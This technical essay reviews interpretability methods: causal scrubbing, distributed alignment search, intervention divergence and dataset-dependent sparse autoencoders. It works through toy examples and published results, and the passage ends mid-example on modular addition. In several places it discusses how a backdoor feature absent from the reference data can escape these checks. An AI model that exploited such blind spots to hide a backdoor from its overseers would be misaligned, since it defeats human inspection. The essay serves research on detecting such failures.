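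The researchers could tell from each low score that they were missing something, but not what it was. They found the refinements by looking at attention patterns, drawing on earlier research and examining the scrubbed model's internal activations. So causal scrubbing helped the search, but they still had to think of each new hypothesis.

There are infinitely many possible hypotheses about directions, because the rewriting works for every u. In two dimensions, 180 tests would cover every direction in steps of 1 degree. But if the activation has 1,000 independent numbers of equal variance and the output is one of them, the score is still cos²θ, and a random direction scores 0.1% on average. Fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰ random directions lie within 30 degrees of the right one, so random guessing is very unlikely to find it. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues describe, instead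 adjusts a direction step by step to improve an intervention score. The direction then comes from the search procedure, with causal scrubbing used at most to score candidates.

### Ties between directions, and features absent from D

Even a search that always finds the highest score could return the wrong direction. Suppose the activation has a third number k, so that h = (f, g, k), and the output is f + k, with k equal to zero on every input in D. The network reads along (0.71, 0, 0.71), and this direction scores 100%. But (1, 0, 0) also scores 100%, because swapping in the rest of the activation from another input in D leaves k at zero, and g does not affect the output. These two directions are 45 degrees apart, and the direction halfway between them scores 96%. A search that moves towards higher scores could therefore stop at either one, depending on where it starts.

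If k represents a backdoor that no input in D triggers, the two directions lead to opposite conclusions about whether the backdoor matters. Causal scrubbing can't show which conclusion is right, because every activation it swaps in comes from D. Geiger and colleagues contrast such swaps with steering, where an experimenter adds a chosen vector to the activations. Steering can move the network along such a direction, but the result may not show how the network normally works.

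Sometimes D has too few suitable inputs even for a feature it contains. Redwood's example is a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one such text exists on the web. If a hypothesis allows swaps only between texts with this property, the method can't test it, because there is no second text to swap in. Redwood suggests generating new inputs with the required property, which would work for features that someone already knows how to describe.

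Superposition raises a similar difficulty. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix considers a toy model with a single neuron that represents two variables. To explain its performance, the researchers expand the output into one term for each variable and a third for the interference between them. They claim that the first two terms matter, and they replace each input's interference with another input's. The average loss stays about the same. Causal scrubbing can therefore test an explanation of a network with superposition, but whoever wrote this expansion already knew which two variables the neuron represented. The appendix concedes that this does not solve the problem of finding a basis in which each component has a single meaning, and that an explanation of this kind has to be about as large as the network would be without superposition. Using causal scrubbing this way requires someone to list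 the features before the test starts, which Greenblatt had hoped anomaly detection could avoid.

### False hypotheses that pass

One of the method's authors came to think of causal scrubbing as calculating a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which one can then compare with the network's real performance. A wrong prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a false hypothesis can also lead to a correct one.

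Scheurer and colleagues found that a wrong hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing when errors cancel out. In one of their examples, the input is two bits, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The model returns the first bit, so it is wrong on half of the inputs, but the hypothesis says it returns the second. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and resamples the first, which improves some answers and worsens others, so the average error stays at about 0.5. If we picture the two bits as the axes of an activation, a direction at right angles to the correct one passes the test. The example is a little unfair because random labels also give an error of 0.5, so the formula for the share of loss recovered divides zero by zero.

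The second example doesn't have this problem. The inputs are lists of digits from 0 to 9 followed by a final number that is either 1 or −1. The label is the sum of the list, and the model outputs the sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the final number. Resampling it changes 1 to −1 in a quarter of cases, which reduces the error to 0, and changes −1 to 1 in another quarter, which raises the error to 4. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random labels, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. Mean squared error would have revealed the mistake, since it rises from 4 to 6.

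Scoring each input separately also reveals the cancellation. The model's error is 2 on both kinds of list, but after scrubbing the average error is 1 for lists ending in 1 and 3 for lists ending in −1. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual inputs for this reason, and they report that researchers at Redwood had begun to do so. In principle, opposite effects could still cancel within a single input, though a commenter thought this less likely in practice. Cancellation also requires a model that makes mistakes. The network in the example with f and g is always right, so scrubbing can only increase its loss.

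Another commenter suggested comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original outputs instead of comparing losses. One of Redwood's authors objected that this would penalise an explanation for not reproducing random interference that has no effect on average performance. Whether such interference is worth explaining depends partly on which inputs one cares about. Another remedy raised in the same discussion is to look for the worst swap that a hypothesis allows instead of using a random one. In the two-bit example, some choice of first bit always makes the answer wrong, so the error rises from 0.5 to 1 and the hypothesis fails.

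False hypotheses can even make a network look better than it is. The appendix describes a game in which the network guesses on easy rounds and outputs "I don't know" on hard ones, where wrong guesses are heavily penalised. Suppose the hypothesis is, falsely, that the network gives the right answer on hard rounds. The algorithm then replaces each hard input with an input that has the same supposed answer. Half of these replacements are easy inputs on which the network guessed that answer, so the scrubbed network gets half of the hard rounds right. With the rewards in the appendix, its average score rises from 0.25 to about 2.6. The hypothesis contains answers to the hard rounds that the network doesn't have, and they leak in through the choice of inputs. Scores for individual inputs would reveal this too.

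Causal scrubbing doesn't help when a hypothesis isn't specific enough. Scheurer and colleagues built a graph that compares two digits between 1 and 9, and tested a hypothesis that describes a different way of comparing them. The two methods always agree on positive digits, so the scrubbed loss was zero on every input, compared with 0.49 for random labels. The hypothesis correctly described the graph's outputs on D but not how it computes them. A commenter noted that the two methods can disagree when one number is positive and the other negative, so an input outside D could expose the error.

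The remedy is to divide the hypothesis into smaller steps and test each one. A hypothesis that represents a sorting program as a single node can't distinguish one sorting method from another, but one with a node for each intermediate result can. For a network, the hypothesis has to state which direction carries the information at each layer, so the researcher has to find those directions first.

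## Can a search guided by interventions find the right direction?

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). With DAS, researchers don't have to guess a direction, but they still have to specify what it should represent, and several directions can share the best score.

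### How the search works

The researcher starts with an account of how the network might solve its task, which must include at least one intermediate variable. They also choose a layer and the number of dimensions that the variable should occupy there. The computer then repeats these steps:

1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Work out from the account what the answer would be if the variable had its value on the source and everything else stayed as it is on the base.
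3. Run the network on both inputs and apply the same rotation to both activations.
4. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base's rotated activation with the source's, and rotate back.
5. Run the rest of the network and compare its answer with the one from step 2.
6. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights alone.

If the variable occupies a single direction u, steps 3 and 4 amount to

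h_new = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base) u.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the account predicts. Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should preserve the behaviour, whereas DAS makes swaps that should change the answer in a predictable way.

The rotation matters because a variable may be spread over several neurons. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network should output yes only when two bits are both 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees, and the output is yes if the two hidden numbers add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we want to replace the base's first bit with the source's, which should change the output to yes. Each hidden number mixes the two bits, so copying the source's first hidden number into the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and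 the output is still no. Rotating back by 20 degrees separates the bits, and swapping the first coordinate then gives the right output.

Geiger and colleagues also trained a small network on a harder task. Given two pairs of objects, it had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did. Their account had a variable for each pair, representing whether its objects matched. In the first hidden layer, DAS reached up to 100% accuracy on its training swaps, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. When they tested an account with a variable for the identity of the first object instead, DAS stayed near 50%, which is chance. So DAS can't make every account fit every network, but a large network gives it more ways to fit one. In untrained networks that answered at chance, DAS had no success when the hidden layer was small, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was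 far larger than the 16-number input.

### Two directions with a perfect score

In the backdoor example, causal scrubbing gave a perfect score to two directions 45 degrees apart. The same happens in a simpler network. Suppose the output is the sum of the activation's two coordinates, and on D the activation is (f, 0), where f is +1 or −1. Then (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both get a perfect score.

DAS can't distinguish between these two directions, because swapping along either one to change f from 1 to −1 gives an output of −1. The swap along (1, 0) produces the activation (−1, 0), which occurs on D, while the swap along the 45-degree direction produces (0, −1), which never does.

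More generally, let Δ be the source's activation minus the base's, and let w be the output weights. A swap along u changes the output by (u·Δ)(u·w), while the correct change is w·Δ. In this example, a direction at an angle θ from (1, 0) produces cos θ (cos θ + sin θ) times the correct change. This factor is 1 at 0 and 45 degrees, and rises to 1.21 halfway between them. If only the sign of the output counts as the answer, any factor above one half is enough to get the answer right, so every direction between −22.5 and 67.5 degrees has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

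The search has this freedom because the activations, unlike those in the cos²θ example, never vary along (0, 1).

Both exact solutions are arguably right, because the network writes f along (1, 0) and reads it along (0.71, 0.71). Whenever a single feature varies and the output is linear, the formula gives a perfect score to both the writing and reading directions. But we can't tell from the result alone whether a direction found by DAS is the writing direction, the reading direction or neither.

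### A direction made from unrelated parts

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed how a direction can pass the test without involving the pathway that normally carries the information. They construct such a direction by adding a dormant direction to a causally disconnected one, meaning one that correlates with the variable but never affects the output.

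In their toy network, the activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries x to the output, the first is disconnected, and the second is dormant. Take a base with x = 1 and a source with x = −1. A swap along (0.71, 0.71, 0) turns (1, 0, 1) into (0, −1, 1), so the output changes from 1 to −1, matching the source's output. The swap does this without changing the third number, because it detects the difference between the inputs in the first number and changes the output through the second. If we swap the first two numbers in full, the activation becomes (−1, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

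One pair of inputs and a linear output are enough to produce such a direction. Let Δ be the difference between the two inputs' activations and w the output's weight vector. The largest change that a swap along a single direction can cause is (|Δ||w| + Δ·w)/2, and the direction halfway between Δ and w achieves it. If Δ and w are at right angles, swapping along this direction changes the output by |Δ||w|/2, even though swapping the whole activation doesn't change it.

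Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for the position of the names. They searched in the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the signal, and among the neurons of layer 8's MLP, which seemed to play no part in the task. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons that reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. They swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how far the model's preference for the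 right name fell. A fall of 100% means the model favours neither name on average, and a larger fall means it favours the wrong one.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
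| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, swapping one direction had a much larger effect than swapping the layer's whole activation, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence later layers. Neither was true in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues checked that the heads thought to send the signal write along the direction they found in the residual stream, and they consider that direction largely faithful to what the model does. When they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, DAS found a direction in that layer with an even stronger effect.

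They repeated the MLP test on factual recall in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), using 40 pairs of facts across eight relations. For each pair, they trained a direction to make the model give one fact's answer to the other's prompt, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Swapping along these directions often changed the answer, but swapping the whole MLP layer had a negligible effect, as did swapping along the direction with its disconnected part removed. They also proved that for any such swap, there is an edit to the layer's weights that changes the layer's output for that prompt in the same way. This may explain why earlier researchers could change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it.

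Makelov and colleagues expect the effect to be common, but their argument is informal. Suppose an early layer sends a signal to a late one through the residual stream, and an MLP sits between them. The MLP reads the stream, so its neurons usually correlate with the signal. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so some pattern of neuron activity would write the signal's direction, even if no natural input produces that pattern. Both the correlation and the ability to write the direction are therefore present even in an MLP that does nothing for the task.

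They recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the swap, and checking how a direction has its effect. But a bottleneck doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the 45-degree example, the later layers receive only the two numbers, and the search still has two solutions.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The two sides overlap, since Atticus Geiger helped develop DAS and co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

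Wu and colleagues argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it also rejects good directions. In the toy network, (0, 0, 1) is obviously the right direction, but it has a disconnected part of (0, −0.4, 0.8), because twice −0.4 plus 0.8 is zero. Without that part, a swap moves the output only 20% as far. The same calculation gives 40% for the supposedly illusory direction, so here the test ranks the two in the wrong order. The result also depends on scale. If we stretch what remains of each direction to length 1, both have their full effect and the test can't separate them, although Wu and colleagues expected this step to make the loss worse.

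Natural inputs usually move activations partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. In the toy network, x writes along (0.71, 0, 0.71), and the output reads along (0, 0.89, 0.45). Even the "right" direction, (0, 0, 1), matches neither. Wu and colleagues would call the alternative direction a discovery about the network's latent causal structure.

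They also find the experiments unconvincing. GPT-2 completes about 92% of the sentences correctly, and they regard flipping 4.2% of its answers as a failure to find anything. They say a fall in the model's preference can mislead, because if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. In the factual recall experiment, each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, and a direction can make the model return the source's answer for one pair without representing anything.

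This last criticism is convincing, since the halfway formula implies that one pair is very easy to fit. The criticism of the 4.2% figure is weaker. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on individual attention heads in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including two that Wang and colleagues had identified as important for the signal. So a component with a low score may still contribute to a signal that many components share. And the comparison between one direction (46.7%) and the whole MLP (−8%) doesn't depend on flipping answers.

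The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main numbers, which were about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They accept that the geometry Makelov and colleagues describe will be common in MLPs, and both groups find that DAS can locate the position signal in the residual stream. Both also warn about overfitting. Makelov and colleagues say the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset, and Wu and colleagues call for many training examples and separate test examples.

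The remaining disagreement is partly about what one wants to know. The MLP direction shows that the network *could* respond to certain patterns of neuron activity, but it is misleading about which directions the network uses on natural inputs, because natural inputs hardly produce those patterns.

### When a swap creates an unnatural activation

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, treat this as a general problem with interventions. They call an activation divergent if an intervention moves it outside the range that natural inputs produce. Divergence is hard to avoid. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that boxes aligned with the axes are the only convex shapes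 for which swapping coordinates never causes divergence. In language models, they found divergence from three common methods: adding the difference between two group averages, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping along learned directions.

Some divergence is harmless. If an intervention moves an activation along a direction that the next layer ignores, that layer's output doesn't change. Similarly, if a later layer responds only to the sign of a number, swapping a large positive value for a small one may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but it doesn't change the behaviour or the conclusion about which direction matters. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. A change that makes no difference to a layer as a whole may still matter to a claim about individual neurons inside it.

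In the harmful cases, the intervention activates something that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a network with three hidden neurons that recognises class A when at least one of them is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second neuron, never the third. Adding the average difference between A and B activations to the activations for a B input makes the network answer A. But for one of the two B inputs, only the third neuron is active after this change. The experiment seems to show how the network recognises A, even though the network reached its answer by a route that no natural input takes.

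Such a side effect can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extension of this example, the network receives an extra number from the context and can also answer C. When that number is 0, the altered B input gets the answer A. When it is 0.9, the same input gets the answer C, which no natural input gets at that value. Finding every such case would mean testing every context.

Grant and colleagues partly address this problem by adding a penalty to the search. For each swap, they collect natural activations from inputs where the variables already have the values that the swap should produce. The penalty grows as the swapped activation moves away from the average of these activations, in distance or angle. They tried this in a language model with seven billion parameters, using Boundless DAS, a version of the method that also learns how many dimensions the variable needs. Small penalties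 reduced the divergence and left the accuracy about the same.

Grant and colleagues also tested a version that applies the penalty only to the directions DAS has assigned to the variables. They measured divergence as how far the swapped activations would have to move to match the natural ones. On artificial activations with ten known classes, training with this penalty alone reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy on held-out classes was almost the same, at 99.9% against 99.7% for ordinary DAS. The directions also worked better on a group of classes not used in training. Across 30 runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on such groups. These results are encouraging, but the setting is very simple, and Grant and colleagues say that reducing divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden route.

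The penalty would select the writing direction in the 45-degree example. When f changes from 1 to −1, the target is (−1, 0). A swap along (1, 0) reaches it exactly, while a swap along the 45-degree direction ends up 1.41 away. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the penalty would also select the writing direction, (0.71, 0, 0.71), which includes the first number even though the output doesn't depend on it. A researcher who wants to know what later layers respond to would still need another method.

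### What the researcher must supply

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS as a "what-then-where" method, because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network. DAS can't start without a variable, because step 2 requires the variable's value on every source input. The researcher doesn't need to know the size of the subspace in advance. The original method requires a manual search over sizes, but Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the boundaries instead.

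The researcher also has to assume that the network represents the variable linearly, which restricts the search to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped that restriction and proved that a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations. In experiments on the sentences about Mary and John, their maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. So a perfect score is evidence about the network only if the search was limited enough that it could have failed. As the models' training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, which suggests that the complexity of the map is informative. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy.

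Even with rotations alone, a perfect score doesn't prove that the network computes the proposed variable. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". They proposed a variable for whether the first word implies the second, and DAS found a subspace with 100% accuracy. A further search split this subspace, with 97 to 98% accuracy, into one part for each word's identity. The subspace therefore stored the two words rather than the relation between them. In the network that compared pairs of objects, a similar search for an object's identity stayed at chance, so that network does seem to store the relation itself. In both cases, the researchers had to think of the rival hypothesis before they could test it.

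DAS still requires a high-level causal model to start from. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the approach as hypothesising such a model and then verifying it. Other methods try to discover the variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) mentions causal feature learning and unsupervised discovery of causal abstractions, and contrasts them with DAS, which searches for an alignment to one given model.

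If a feature varies on D and someone can describe it, interventions can lead a search to a direction nobody had proposed, which is more than Greenblatt's doubt about causal scrubbing might suggest. Interventions can do much less for an atypical feature that is absent from D. A swap along a mixed direction, like the one at 45 degrees, can reveal that the output responds to a dormant direction. But no two inputs in D differ in the feature, so the search has no examples from which to learn which feature would move the activation along the dormant direction.

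## On which distributions does an explanation reveal the directions?

Most of the failures so far involve a feature that doesn't vary on the reference distribution D, so an obvious remedy is to use a broader D. Olah and researchers at Redwood discussed how far this remedy can go in another comment thread. The thread began with the question of whether one can understand a network without referring to any data.

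### The exchange about one-layer transformers

The thread followed a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research about transformers with one attention layer. Shlegeris and some other readers had understood Elhage and colleagues to claim, in an earlier paper, that one can read such a network's behaviour directly off its weights as a list of rules called skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram makes Z more likely to be the next token if X appeared earlier and the current token is Y.

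His counterexample has four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The network has to predict the fourth letter from the first three. Given any one earlier letter, T and F are equally likely, and no sum of skip-trigrams solves the task. Two attention heads can solve it. If the string contains B, the first head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and writes T for C or F for D. The second head handles the strings that begin with B.

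The first head's weights therefore contain the rule "C means T", but a B switches the rule off, because a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others. Shlegeris imagined a head in a real language model that predicts related nouns in news articles but has no effect in code, because it attends strongly to Python keywords and writes nothing when it does. Anyone who listed the head's noun pairs from its weights would expect it to be active in code too. He concluded that interpretability researchers should accept that a model's internals depend on facts about the data, and work with this dependence.

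One commenter wondered whether the data merely allow a simpler description, since the network computes the same function on every input. This seems right for the four strings, but the simpler description can be a bad one. If the distribution D contains only the two strings that begin with A, the rule "C gives T and D gives F" predicts every output, and an explanation can omit the second head and every direction it reads. The rule is right on only half of the four strings.

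Olah agreed that data are useful. He compared understanding even a small network to reverse-engineering a compiled Linux kernel with no knowledge of operating systems, where it helps a lot to watch the program run. Data are also necessary for identifying some skip-trigrams as bugs, since the weights implement both the mistaken ones and the useful ones. But he mainly wants to know whether a model will be safe off its distribution, so he was much more worried about explanations that hold only on a narrow D than about global explanations with gaps. When his account of arithmetic failed on the full training data, the gaps bothered him less than how it had misled him about what the components mostly do. As an exception, he would reluctantly let some parts of an explanation depend on the entire training distribution, if a compelling theoretical argument showed that this captures everything and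 will generalise. He also suggested that one should be able to apply a global explanation to a particular distribution, just as one can use his table of binding strengths to work out which proteins will block others in a given mixture.

A broader D can show that an explanation is wrong in two ways, which Olah thought people confused. Suppose a researcher calls a neuron a golden retriever detector, and it turns out to respond to the floppy ears of several breeds. The researcher described the feature wrongly but was right that the neuron represents one thing. If the neuron instead turns out to respond mostly to something unrelated to dogs, the narrow D misled the researcher about the neuron itself. When the explanation is of a direction, the first mistake requires relabelling it, while the second may mean finding a different direction.

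A Redwood researcher in the thread mostly agreed with him about narrow tasks. The researcher doubted that studying a large model on a narrow task teaches much more than studying a small model trained on that task. For example, after skimming perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 passages of web text, the researcher considered the task with the sentences about Mary and John marginal to what GPT-2 does. There could still be reasons to study a narrow set of inputs, such as strange behaviour on them, but the explanation would probably have to refer to a broader distribution.

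Olah said he might even prefer the small model. In a large model, other circuits probably share space with the circuit under study, and they may stay inactive until someone tests a broader distribution D. In a small model studied on all of its training data, either the features have enough room to avoid superposition or the superposition shows up as loss that the explanation doesn't recover.

By 2025, Olah's group was often working with the narrowest distribution possible, a single input. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference. These graphs describe why a model behaves as it does on one example. They now think interference is a central problem in getting from single examples to a global account. So two years after the thread, the group was still aiming for the global explanation Olah had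 asked for there, but had worked on local ones first.

### Directions for data points

Training data also influence which directions a network has. Henighan and colleagues trained toy networks on lists of 10,000 features, each present with probability 1 in 1,000. They scaled every example to length 1, and the networks compressed it into two dimensions. With few training examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the activations for the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example. When there were many examples, the directions of five features formed a pentagon and the network barely represented the other features.

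A little arithmetic shows why the feature directions look messy. Among 100 examples, about 90% of the features never occur and another 9% occur in exactly one example. A feature that occurs once always appears with the same nine or so companions, and reconstruction alone can't reliably separate such features, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out for sparse autoencoders. Suppose the examples X₁, X₂, … are perpendicular and the network places them at the corners h₁, h₂, … of a polygon. The smallest weights that do this are

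W = h₁X₁ᵀ + h₂X₂ᵀ + …

If a feature appears only in the third example, its column of W is a multiple of h₃, so all such features write along the same direction.

An explanation of this network built on its training set could be entirely correct. It would list the 100 directions the network uses, one for each example. But a researcher who expected each direction to represent a general feature would be wrong, because this network hasn't learned general features. A new input that combines features from several training examples would land somewhere between their corners.

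The amount of data a network needs to learn general features is less clear. Adam Jermyn varied how often features occurred and found that networks switched to general features once the dataset contained each feature roughly ten times, or about 10,000 examples at the original frequency. Changing the weight decay didn't affect this threshold. He also replicated the main experiment, but his networks switched at around 20,000 examples, compared with around 5,000 in the original. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn replicated most of the findings with fewer features that each occurred more often.

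Between the two regimes, the networks seemed to store neither examples nor features, and the team worried that this was a counterexample to the idea that features are directions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) traces this to training runs that had failed to find the best solution. With better training, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, when each feature had occurred about 500 times. Above roughly 1,000 examples, the memorising networks gradually switched from storing single examples to storing clusters of similar ones. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary ones shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. If they hold up, a network can fit its training set better with less general directions, even when the training set looks large.

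In one of Jermyn's runs with repeated data, a single example appeared five times among 30,000, and the network gave it its own direction, alongside those for four general features. A random sample of 1,000 training examples has about an 85% chance of missing the repeated one. Someone who built an explanation on such a sample would probably identify the four general directions correctly but find no evidence that the network uses the fifth. Henighan and colleagues leave open whether any of this applies to real models.

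### Directions that matter on only part of D

Broadening D creates another difficulty, because most scores are averages. If changing the activation along a direction moves the output by 2 on half of the inputs and by 0 on the rest, the average effect is 1, which makes the direction look moderately important on every input.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an example of this from the sentences about Mary and John. One feature from a sparse autoencoder seemed quite important for the task when tested on all the sentences, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The paper recommends reporting how much an effect varies between inputs as well as its average. Removing inputs until the variation disappears is a poor solution, because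 a researcher who tries enough subsets will find one that fits. The author expected the rest of the circuit to pass a similar check, but hadn't tested this rigorously.

D can mislead researchers even when the dictionary is fixed, because they use D to decide which of its latents matter. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looks for latents that show whether a question is answerable in the open language model family Gemma 2. On the dataset used to choose them, the best latents were right about 80% of the time, compared with 90% for linear probes trained on the same data. On other datasets these latents often did worse, even where the dictionary contained others that worked well. A researcher who started with a different dataset could therefore have picked a different direction for answerability from the same dictionary.

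### Dictionaries trained on different text

Training the dictionary on different text also changes the available directions. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of a small chat model, one on 400 million tokens of general text, mostly from the web, and the other on 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations. Each explained about 81% of the activation variance on its own kind of text and 74 to 75% on the other kind.

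Kissane and colleagues then tried to reconstruct a known direction, the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. A single latent from the chat dictionary came closer to it than 32 latents from the general one. The text mattered even more than the model. A dictionary trained on chat text using activations from the base model, before its chat training, reconstructed the direction better than one trained on general text using activations from the chat model. They suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in general text to be worth one of the dictionary's 32,768 latents, which would be another case of a rare feature that hardly affects the score. They trained only one dictionary per dataset for each model, and the models were tiny by current standards.

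Training on the task of interest can thus help. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) found something similar for GPT-2 Small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used labels to build reference directions for the sentences about Mary and John. For example, the direction for "the right answer is Mary" is the average activation over such sentences minus the average over all sentences. Dictionaries trained on the task and dictionaries trained on web text both contained interpretable latents for the task. Some of the task-trained dictionaries could also be used to edit the names and their order about as effectively as the reference directions. This is good evidence for using a narrow D to control behaviour on that same D. It doesn't address Olah's worry, because the reference directions come from the same sentences and wouldn't capture anything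 else the components do.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that the field should move from broad dictionaries to dictionaries for single domains. On broad text, a dictionary of limited size uses its latents for the most common patterns. The paper's dictionaries for medical text had more specific and more interpretable medical features than general ones did. This might be enough for a hospital that only wants to know how a model processes medical notes, but someone looking for a backdoor would first have to know which domain contains it.

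Two dictionaries can differ even when trained on identical data, so these comparisons need a baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights and found that two dictionaries for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares the effects of starting weights and training text in GPT-2 Small. About 55% of features matched when only the starting weights differed. When the text differed, between 6% and 29% matched, and the match was lowest between simple children's stories and broad web text. The method let several features match the same counterpart, so all of these percentages are probably too high, but this affects both comparisons. The choice of text seems to matter more than the starting weights, at least in this one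 small model.

Unfamiliar text can also make the result less repeatable. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of dictionaries whose training differed only in the starting weights. For the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, the two dictionaries shared 29% of their features when trained on text generated by the model and 13% when trained on FLAN, a set of instructions unlike the model's training data. In the 1.4-billion version the gap was smaller (71% against 61%), and two other instruction sets made almost no difference. For all five models tested with web text, at least one of the two web collections gave more repeatable features than the model's own text, although Cho and colleagues had hoped for the opposite. They think the web collections were diverse enough to cover what the models can do, which fits the general case for a broad D.

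The most recent measurement keeps the source of the text fixed and varies the amount. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small random samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both picked out the same counterpart in the reference and both lay within about 46 degrees of it. That sounds loose, but two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. For Gemma-2-2B, the shares recovered were:

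| Activations used | ReLU dictionary | BatchTopK dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The dictionaries trained on 25 and 50 million activations preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, and training on 5 million left only a modest gap. Someone who tracked only that measure would have stopped collecting data long before the directions settled. Different starting weights probably don't explain the mismatch. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights.

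They also prove that a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it, under several conditions. One is that every best possible dictionary for D contains the same features. If this is false, for instance because two features always occur together in D, more data from D can't make it true. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations that were as far apart as possible instead of sampling at random, the dictionaries' features were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions less well.

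### A network whose directions came out

Researchers have recovered the directions used by at least one kind of network and confirmed them thoroughly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the right answer is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs and tested it on the rest.

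The network treats addition as rotation. For certain whole numbers k, called frequencies, it represents a as a point on a circle at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113. It then combines the two inputs to get the sine and cosine of w_k(a + b). For each possible answer c, it calculates

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c).

This equals 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds up the results for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several frequencies because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too low gets 0.998. If all five frequencies have equal weight, that answer totals 1.4 and the right answer totals 5.

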